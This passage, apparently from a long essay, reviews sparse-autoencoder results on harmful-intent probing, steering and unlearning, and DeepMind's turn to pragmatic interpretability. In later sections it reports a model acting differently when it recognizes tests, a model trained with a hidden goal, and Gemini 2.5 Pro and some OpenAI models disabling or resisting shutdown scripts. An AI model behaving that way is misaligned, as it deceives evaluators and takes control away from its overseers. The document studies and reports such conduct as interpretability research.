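The team chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for help with something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with text meant to get past refusals, such as role-play instructions. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained.

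They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. A further 3,850 prompts formed an out-of-distribution set, which came from other collections and contained disguises and harmless alterations that did not appear in training.

The team expected SAEs to do well on this last set. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn patterns that hold only in the training data. A probe limited to a few SAE latents would have to rely on a few concepts. If those concepts were relevant to the task, such as danger or violence, the probe should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

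The linear probe was almost perfect. The team measured its AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on out-of-distribution prompts, where the team had predicted an advantage. The gap was not huge, and five or more latents were enough to close most of it.

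Smith and colleagues suspected that the problem was their particular SAEs. These had been trained on ordinary text formatted as chat, rather than on the model's own replies, so they might have missed concepts specific to chat. The team trained new SAEs on real chat data and finetuned the old ones by briefly continuing their training on the same data. Both approaches helped about equally, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Other variations, such as adding the harmful prompts to the finetuning data, made no clear difference.

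The researchers also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, to separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of using only a few latents. This probe scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on the out-of-distribution set. Finetuning reduced the second gap to 0.039. The SAE had therefore discarded some information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

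### How much the experiment can show

The linear probe scored 0.999, and the team was surprised that such a simple method did so well on a task that seemed complicated. That score left SAEs almost no room to do better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SAEs fell short of a simple alternative on this task, but it provides little evidence about tasks on which linear probes struggle.

The linear probe also benefited from the SAE, because the researchers removed the accidental differences the SAE had revealed in the data before making the final comparison. These included the formatting differences mentioned earlier and the fact that only the harmless collection contained questions, which a latent for question marks had picked up. Without this cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

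It is also unclear why the SAE probes fell short. Perhaps harmful intent, as the data's labelers understood it, is not a combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case probes on even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. Perhaps the model has the right concepts but the SAE missed or blurred them, which better training might fix. Or SAEs may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to pick the meaningful ones. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were partly right. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at detecting harmful intent.

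They called the result disheartening but said that it would not have been enough to change their direction by itself.

### Probing across 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes much more widely, on 113 datasets. The tasks included telling front-page headlines from others and judging whether one statement followed from another. They made conditions difficult for ordinary probes, hoping to bring out the strengths of SAEs. Some probes were trained on as few as two examples. Others were trained on very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, trained with up to half of the labels flipped, or tested on data that differed from the training data.

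If researchers try many SAE probes and report the best test result, SAEs can look good by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the two picks on separate test data. With plenty of clean data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. Adding them did not meaningfully improve average performance with scarce or unbalanced data either. For flipped labels and shifted data, where validation scores would be misleading, they compared an SAE probe directly with a standard one and again found no overall advantage for SAEs.

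In one case the researchers could see what had gone wrong. A latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

A team at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse related to biology. Its probes combined information from every token in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team also combined tokens, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt. Kantamneni and Engels say they had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results repeatedly disappeared when they tried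 hard to find a strong baseline.

SAEs were more useful for finding mistakes in data. One latent appeared to detect ungrammatical text, but its output often conflicted with the labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the official one for 25% of them. On the apparently mislabeled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a linear probe. The probe could also have exposed the bad labels, but the latent made them easier to notice. Kantamneni and Engels add that their baseline method might miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important pattern in a dataset.

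One reader objected that even a perfect SAE could do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison. All the probes used the same layer of the model, and the relevant concept might be clear only at another layer. Ordinary probes can compensate by combining many weak clues, which a probe on a few SAE latents cannot do. A respondent conceded that the choice of layer slightly favored the baselines but doubted that it mattered much. The respondent also agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants to use SAEs to discover unexpected features.

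### Removing knowledge

Developers may want a model to forget dangerous information but keep everything else. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to do this by changing a model's latents. They used only multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which made it unlikely that the model had been guessing. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for one of their two small models.

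Setting a relevant latent to zero had no effect, so the researchers had to force it to a negative value whenever it would have been active. In one example, zeroing a latent for evolution and natural selection did not change the model's answer, but setting it to around −20 shifted nearly all of the model's probability from the right answer to a wrong one. The model's answers to unrelated questions did not get worse.

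Removing more knowledge required changing many latents at once, which increased the side effects. SAEs removed about as much knowledge as an existing method based on finetuning, but did more damage to the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions. They seemed to do less damage to its predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to change a great deal for the approach to succeed.

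### Steering, and the replies

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output moves toward some concept, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering toward 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three scores 0.

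Asking the model to include the concept worked best, with an average score of 0.894. SAEs averaged 0.165, lower than difference-in-means at 0.239. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations.

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels they had used to choose latents. These automatically written descriptions often captured particular words and missed more abstract ideas. Two groups have since tried to choose latents better.

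Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that affect the output, and find that few do both well. A latent that responds to the word "primary" may detect it very well, but turning it up made the model write "school" over and over. Turning up a latent that promoted words for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. To find the latents that affect output, the researchers turned up each latent on a neutral phrase and measured whether its associated words became more likely.

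These are the scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. LoRA finetunes a model with little compute by training a small number of added weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without selection, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with strictest selection, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

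Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but selection raised their own SAE scores by a factor of only about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest must come from other differences between the two experiments. The comparison with LoRA may also overstate how well SAEs perform, because discarding poor latents probably discards their concepts too, while LoRA was tested on the full list.

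Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They matched latents to the tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches in each subject and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. For several subjects, SAEs then scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting still did better, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a hard standard to meet, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful in research than in products.

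The replies weaken the claim that SAE latents are bad for steering, since much of the original failure came from an auxiliary assumption about which latents to use. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual practice of choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behavior is still not the best one. But the replies do not show that SAEs beat simpler methods, because prompting, the simplest method, still performs much better. The approach with Stack Exchange tags also needs labeled examples, and part of the original appeal of SAEs was that they did not need them.

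### How the negative results add up

Smith and colleagues said that no single negative result was strong evidence against SAEs, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They changed their minds because the negative results accumulated. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave the same explanation in a discussion that Marks copied into the comments on the post. He listed several failures on practical tasks, a growing number of known defects in SAEs, and successes that were mostly niche or contrived.

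Weak results can combine, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.5 chance that SAEs will become an important practical tool, and that each negative result is 1.5 times as likely if they won't as if they will. One such result lowers the chance to 0.4. Four independent ones lower it to 0.16, because they multiply the odds against SAEs by 1.5⁴, or about 5.

The results on harmful intent, probing, steering and unlearning were not independent. The experiments all used SAEs from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models, and members of the DeepMind team helped write the papers on probing and unlearning. A defect in that collection could have affected all four results, much as a single stain affected all of Palmer's stomach samples. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this worry by repeating their main results with another group's SAEs on a Llama model,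 and Farrell and colleagues trained some SAEs of their own. The combined evidence is therefore probably stronger than a single result but weaker than four independent ones.

Smith and colleagues also mention successes with SAEs in removing concepts from image generators, auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about collections of text. They gave less weight to an experiment where SAEs stopped a model from writing regular expressions, because that is a simple concept that an SAE would probably capture easily. By December 2025 the team knew of another apparent success, in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though not when the text was only in English.

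### Sorting the team's reasons

Some of the team's reasons were evidence against claims about SAEs. The claim that SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks lost much of its support, at least for the tasks and SAEs that people had tested. The team also cited defects such as feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. These defects count against the claim that latents correspond neatly to a model's concepts.

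Training SAEs also takes a lot of compute at the outset, while linear probes take little and worked extremely well. The team wanted to pursue other projects, including comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. In the formula from the previous section, a lower chance of success for SAEs reduced p, and the attractive alternatives raised the value that SAEs had to beat. The team didn't publish an estimate of either, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

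The team suspected that the field had overinvested in SAEs. This is a judgment about how many people should work on them, and it could be correct even if SAEs are useful. According to Smith and colleagues, the large investment made most sense while people hoped that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. If SAEs are just a useful tool, fewer people should be improving them. The judgment also depends on how many others are working on SAEs, so it would become less true as people left.

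The team gave a fuller account in December 2025, when it also explained a change in its overall goal. It said it had deprioritized SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, though it did not consider them useless. It also criticized its own methods. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active latents. In hindsight, the team thought the first six months of this work had taught it little about whether SAEs could make a model's activations understandable, and that it had learned far more from practical tasks.

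By then, Google DeepMind's overall view was that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

### Disagreement about what the failures meant

Marks disagreed with Nanda about what the probing experiment tested. Nanda thought a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts should have done better. Marks replied that even an SAE that fully decomposed activations into understandable parts might not help a sparse probe generalize. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of reasonable concepts, which is not a claim specific to SAEs.

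He also thought some of the disappointment applied to interpretability as a whole. If a simple method solves a task without requiring any understanding of the model, interpretability was less necessary for that task than people had supposed. On this view, a researcher who leaves SAEs for another interpretability method may have drawn too narrow a conclusion. Arthur Conmy, a member of the DeepMind team, largely agreed and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

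Nanda answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so SAEs should be useful for it if their justification is practical. He would have been content with a slightly worse result, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because they were poor or because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

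Another commenter proposed a fairer test of SAEs. An SAE is supposed to find the concepts a model uses, which may differ slightly from those of the people who label data. Researchers could therefore test whether latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it is about to refuse a request. Failing this test would be more damaging to SAEs than failing to predict human labels.

Marks named one kind of task where he expected interpretability to have an advantage. Suppose a classifier that infers people's professions from their biographies has learned to rely on gender, and nobody has data that would separate gender from profession. A researcher who can recognize the latents for gender can still switch them off. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well in his example. He thought the argument still held, though the demonstration was less impressive.

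How much the results should have changed people's minds about SAEs depended on what they had hoped for. Marks was not greatly disappointed, because he had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of sorting activations into groups, with some connection to the model's mechanisms. He agreed that people who had wanted a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents probably did need to change their views a lot.

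### SAEs after the decision

The DeepMind team later produced more SAEs than before. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection for the newer Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It contains SAEs for every layer, along with transcoders, which are similar networks that learn to predict the output of part of a model from its input. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the team as saying the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

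Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that the team has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs. The release does not clearly conflict with that decision, because it supplies existing kinds of SAE to people who want to use them, whereas fundamental research tries to understand and improve SAEs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex behavior in several steps. A large company may also have reason to train SAEs once and share them, because each academic group would otherwise have to pay the high initial costs itself.

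Anthropic researchers continued to use SAE latents alongside other methods when auditing models. In one exercise, they trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams to discover it. SAEs helped, but Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

In a higher-stakes test, Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model no longer misbehaved on existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, its rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team considered this a great success for work on model internals, but pointed out that SAEs had not beaten ordinary steering, despite years of hope that they would provide cleaner directions.

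OpenAI researchers also used SAE latents in 2025 to investigate why training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it misbehave in others. The DeepMind team still recommended SAEs for this kind of exploratory work.

Academic researchers also kept working on the tasks that had gone badly. Besides the papers on steering, *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) appeared about 18 months after DeepMind's announcement. Jørgensen and Hansen wrote in May 2026 that the early optimism about SAEs had faded, but they thought SAEs could partly justify it.

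### What would bring the team back

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that they could imagine returning to SAE research if they had a particularly important and tractable direction, or if there were significant progress on some of the core problems. They recommended that researchers who continued this work focus less on improving reconstruction and more on understanding why SAEs fall short on practical tasks.

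Only the team can say whether it has found a direction it considers important enough, but in December 2025 it still described the research as deprioritized.

Progress on the core problems is easier for others to judge, although the team did not say how much would be significant. One possible advance is Matryoshka training, which requires smaller parts of an SAE's dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. The team called it an optimistic sign in March 2025, and according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, it helps the new SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws. But SAEs trained this way still missed most of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Kantamneni and colleagues had also compared eight SAE designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka. Newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the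 trend was not statistically significant.

Better selection of latents has improved steering, and Nelson and colleagues have made SAEs somewhat more stable, but by late 2026 this progress had not clearly met the condition. An SAE that clearly beats strong baselines on a task people care about would be convincing. The original prompts about harmful intent can no longer serve as that task, because a linear probe already classifies them almost perfectly.

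## Reframing: when the goal of the research changes

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had cut back on SAEs and announced a new goal for its work as a whole. Outsiders may find such a change harder to judge than a failed prediction or a budget decision, because a team that keeps missing its goal can switch to one it already meets. However, a team that discovers its goal is a bad one should change it.

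### Criticizing a goal

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan argued that people can reason about whether to have a goal, not only about how to reach it. He was rejecting the view, common among philosophers of science, that goals are matters of taste, and he described several ways to show that a goal is a bad one.

The simplest way to criticize a research goal is to show that nobody can reach it. Proving universal laws is one such goal, because no finite number of observations can logically prove them. A goal can also be too vague. People who want theories to be "elegant" often can't say what they mean. Or the goal may be clear, but scientists can't tell when they have reached it. Laudan controversially put truth in this group, since scientists have no test for whether a theory is true.

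A goal can also conflict with what researchers do. In the eighteenth century many scientists, following Newton, said they wanted only theories they could derive from observation. Yet they were explaining electricity, heat and gravity with invisible fluids and particles. Critics accused David Hartley, who proposed an ether in the nerves, and Georges-Louis Le Sage, who explained gravity by streams of tiny particles, of breaking the rule. Both replied that the rule was wrong, and that a hypothesis about invisible things was legitimate if its consequences fitted observations. In Laudan's account, scientists eventually changed their official goals to match their practice.

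These criticisms rule out some goals but don't single out a best one, and Laudan expected reasonable scientists to keep disagreeing. None of the criticisms rules out a goal merely because it is very difficult.

### A test for an honest reframing

Lakatos offers a way to recognize when a reframing is an excuse. He called a research programme progressive if changes to its theories lead to new predictions and at least some of them come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain facts already known. In a 1973 lecture, he illustrated progress with Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to correctly predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758. His example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that revolution would come first in the most industrialized countries, and they explained why it came in Russia only after it had happened.

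Lakatos's contrast between progressive and degenerating programmes was about theories, but it also applies to goals. A new goal is suspicious if it only turns a team's existing failures into successes, and more credible if it sets a target the team has not yet met. Lakatos allowed researchers to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they didn't deny its poor record.

P. F. Strawson raised a different worry in a 1963 essay on Rudolf Carnap. Carnap recommended explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact, more useful one. Zoologists did this with the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales. Strawson objected that someone who is puzzled by an everyday concept learns nothing about it from a replacement. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Even an excellent textbook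 would change the subject. Carnap answered that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for many purposes, while specialized tools do particular jobs better. Who is right probably depends on what the person wanted the old concept for.

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a reframing:

1. Does the team name the old goal and say what has become of it?
2. Does the new goal serve the purpose that the old one served?
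3. Could the team fail to reach the new goal?
4. Has the team judged its earlier work by the new standard?

A team could do well on all four parts of the test and still have chosen badly, because the test measures only whether the team has been straightforward about the change.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. In its ambitious form, the goal is to reverse engineer the network completely, explaining everything it computes in terms people can follow. Google DeepMind's team gave this up as its own goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

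The new approach begins with a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can try this on future models yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for the goal. For example, they might take a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test and try to suppress the recognition. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers believe they had come closer to the North Star. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail.

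The team gave several reasons for the change. Models had become more interesting because they now did things researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognizing tests and exploiting flaws in how people score them. The team also wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the possibility of AGI within two to five. Finally, it was disappointed with progress toward the old goal.

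The disappointment fits Laudan's list rather well. The team thought complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach. SAEs and similar methods left errors that showed no sign of going away, and when a researcher switched off one component of a network, others took over and hid what it did. The team also had little way to judge its progress. It had improved how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, but it could not say how much error would be acceptable or what a smaller error would let anyone do. It also saw a conflict between goal and practice, because it considered SAEs too inaccurate to count as reverse engineering at all.

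None of this shows that the goal is unattainable in Laudan's strict sense. Google DeepMind says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment, and it doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing them. It argues that reverse engineering should be one of several approaches, and that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on proxy tasks. This is an argument about priorities, and it depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives.

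### The motivating example

The team's main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised its measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations. They found the direction by taking the difference between the activations on two kinds of prompt, one stating that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user.

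The direction that worked best came from a single pair of prompts. The researchers didn't have to reverse-engineer the model, and they understood very little of what went on inside it.

The first percentage describes a model that suspected a test, and the second describes a model that researchers had altered, so neither is the model's true rate of misbehavior. The direction may also have been partly related to behaving well, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehavior that the researchers then measured. DeepMind's team doubted that this had happened but considered it important to check. The example is therefore strong evidence that the 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence for any particular rate in its place.

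### How the pragmatic turn does on the test

The team openly asked whether it was just giving up on its old goal, and answered that in a strictly technical sense it was. A longtime skeptic of the field thanked Nanda for this in the comments, remarking that most people change course quietly. Nanda was less careful in a talk the day after the post appeared, where he dismissed the pursuit of near-complete understanding as basically useless, apparently with the Sonnet audit in mind. The post says only that this pursuit is not the best use of one more researcher.

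Whether the new goal serves the old purpose depends on how one describes that purpose. The team had always hoped that understanding networks would help AGI go well, and with the pragmatic approach it now pursues that aim more directly. But people also hoped, as Nanda mentions, that complete reverse engineering would let them say for certain that a model contained no deception. Steering a model on a proxy task can't provide that assurance. The team thinks it probably wasn't available anyway, but people who wanted it have still lost something.

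Strawson's objection applies more fully to people who wanted an understanding of networks for its own sake. The team accepts that its broader approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense and considers the label unimportant. It used to require that work both use a model's internals and aim at understanding, but now it accepts work that does either. For example, subtracting a direction to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested uses internals without much understanding, while reading the reasoning a model writes before answering can give understanding without using internals.

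This wider definition makes the new goal easier to reach. A method can fail on a single proxy task, as SAEs did on harmful intent, but a team that chooses its own tasks has many chances to succeed. Suppose a useless method has a 20% chance of appearing to beat the baseline on any one task. If researchers try it on ten independent tasks, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The team also lets researchers on exploratory projects choose a proxy task at the end, to fit what they have discovered. It recommends setting a time limit, often two weeks, and dropping a project if researchers can't find a task after real effort. That helps, but outsiders would also need to know how many projects the team dropped.

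Proxy tasks can also mislead when a method does well on them without solving the real problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly reasons that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. Researchers are supposed to notice such a gap and change the task. This is sensible, but the same freedom would let them change a task because their methods were doing badly on it.

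The team applied the new standard to both its disappointing early work on SAEs and some of its successes. One success was its research on how models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. The team now valued this research mainly as evidence that SAEs were good for exploration, and less for what it revealed about false answers.

More controversially, it proposes judging everyone's ambitious work the same way, by results on tasks rather than by reconstruction error. Researchers who never adopted the pragmatic goal may reasonably object. The demand is milder than it sounds, though, because a proxy task can test understanding, as in the exercise where teams had to discover a model's hidden goal. Correctly predicting how a small change to the prompt will alter a model's behavior would also count.

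### The defense of the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within a week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work but admitted that it might be impossible.

Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each one provides a little information, and the programmer may form a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to future models, because researchers who don't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working.

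His evidence that the goal is not hopeless comes from comparing circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular behavior. In 2022 researchers worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. These heads have over 1,500 channels in total (64 each), and the circuit left out another major type of component. Gao's team instead trained small models from scratch with nearly all their connections set to zero. In these models, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough to explain behavior of roughly similar complexity.

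One of the circuits closes a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons turn the opening mark into two signals, one indicating that a quotation mark is present and the other indicating its type. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model produces the matching mark.

To check such a circuit, the researchers replaced each part of the model outside it with that part's average value over the whole range of training text. If the model can still do the task, the circuit is sufficient for it. Gao calls this a stronger check than the one in the 2022 study, but weaker than the best available. He acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections in these models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits, and that the method can't scale to the largest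 models. He hopes it will lead first to an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that studying that model would show how to go further.

Research can fail to meet Gao's goal. Every existing interpretability method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker measures and make them stricter as the methods improve. This partly answers DeepMind's complaint that the ambitious goal gave no useful feedback, because researchers can tell whether they are doing better, although nobody knows what score would amount to full understanding.

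### When a weakened goal becomes the other goal

One commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" meant. If it meant that a person could answer any question about a model, the commenter thought it unattainable, because models contain far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even if the person only had to answer one question at a time, with long enough to look up what was relevant, a completely reliable answer would still require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would make it false.

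The defender could then settle for strong but inconclusive arguments. At that point, the commenter asked, why call the goal ambitious and not pragmatic?

This is Laudan's kind of criticism, and it shows that weakening the ambitious goal far enough makes it the same as the other, though in practice the two still lead to different research. Gao's team trains unusual small models to make them understandable, and a researcher trying to fix a problem in Claude or Gemini this year would have little reason to do that. The commenter liked most of the ambitious projects, wanted them to continue and doubted that the two sides disagreed much about what to do. They mostly objected to justifying research by how good it would be to have something that is probably impossible.

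Another reader offered a better argument for the ambitious side than its analogy with debugging. Pragmatic methods often find a signal of bad behavior and then train or select models to reduce it. This favors models that hide the signal, so the methods may become less useful the more people rely on them. With a full understanding of a model, researchers might be able to find the cause of the behavior and correct it there. The reader thought a project should count as "promising" if it could produce useful results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. DeepMind's team uses a stricter standard, with short time limits and a concern about the next two to five years. Much of the disagreement seems to come from this difference in time horizons.

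### Has the field given up on understanding?

Some critics objected to the style of reasoning. In a discussion of DeepMind's post, one argued that asking how each project will help, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. To this critic, everyone seemed to have given up on the kind of science that could solve alignment. A respondent answered that most progress comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can succeed should usually prefer it.

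DeepMind's team conceded that curiosity-driven research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. The team still expected the field to do too much of this research, because most researchers enjoy it.

Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to judge a method both by what researchers learn about the model and by whether the method improves some measure of behavior. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), the blogger yogesh expects the second standard to displace the first, because studying a model's internals takes extra work and simpler methods that skip it will often score better. The surviving projects would then be those that beat the simpler methods, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

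The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Anthropic warned that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the translation may describe things that aren't there. yogesh concludes that the method may fail as both understanding and safety work. The warning is a good reason not to count useful output as understanding without further tests, but it doesn't show that the pursuit of scores caused the problem or led better explanations to lose their funding. The worry about incentives is reasonable, but so far it is mainly a prediction.

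### Both programmes in 2026

By July 2026 the pragmatic programme had practical results. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that DeepMind's researchers had helped put probes into production to guard against misuse of Gemini. The researchers had also built agents that show safety researchers how a model's behavior has changed between two versions, and several of the company's alignment projects were already using these agents.

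A third line of work, model forensics, investigates whether a model's suspicious behavior comes from a bad motive. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it could finish a set of math problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so conflicting instructions do not explain the behavior in every model.

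Shah and Farquhar work at DeepMind and were summarizing their colleagues' achievements, so they had little reason to list the proxy tasks on which nothing worked. The production probes are the most convincing achievement because people outside the research team depend on them. Probing is also a simple method that existed long before the pragmatic turn. Its success is consistent with the team's advice to try simple methods first, but it is unclear how much the new goal contributed.

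The ambitious programme has achieved less at the scale of commercial models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, concludes that the programme's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings and that it is unclear whether they will transfer to the most advanced models. The survey's source for this is from 2022, so it is a poor guide to recent progress, but other evidence suggests the same. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presented a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted. GPT-1, Gao's intermediate target, has about 117 million parameters.

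Barez and colleagues rate the pragmatic approach as highly scalable and likely to have an effect soon, and rate the ambitious approach low on both. They rate the ambitious approach higher on robustness to deception by the model, and recommend it to anyone whose main aim is to guarantee the long-term absence of harmful behavior. These ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, but they support the view that the pragmatic goal serves only part of the old one's purpose.

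### Using SAEs to find the unexpected

A narrower reframing concerns SAEs themselves. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), three of whom also wrote the theory of atomic features discussed earlier, argue that the good and bad results on SAEs come from different kinds of task. SAEs lost in tasks such as probing, steering and unlearning, where someone names a concept at the start and the tool has to act on it. They did well when the task was to find an "unknown" concept, meaning only one that the researcher couldn't have named in advance. Such a concept can still be a familiar idea. An editor knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it makes people click on headlines.

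Their clearest example is a method for generating hypotheses, from a study that Movva led. The researchers started with headlines and the number of clicks each received. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, for instance that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly or using older ways of finding topics and phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

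Peng and colleagues also explain why the two kinds of task should differ. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe on the original has an advantage. Prompting also has an advantage at steering because of how developers train chat models. But neither a probe nor a prompt supplies a list of candidate concepts when nobody knows what to look for.

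Errors also matter less in discovery. If a latent misses a third of the headlines it should detect, a classifier that relies on it will be wrong on those headlines. But a researcher who only wants an idea can read the latent's description, label the headlines directly and test the idea without using the SAE again.

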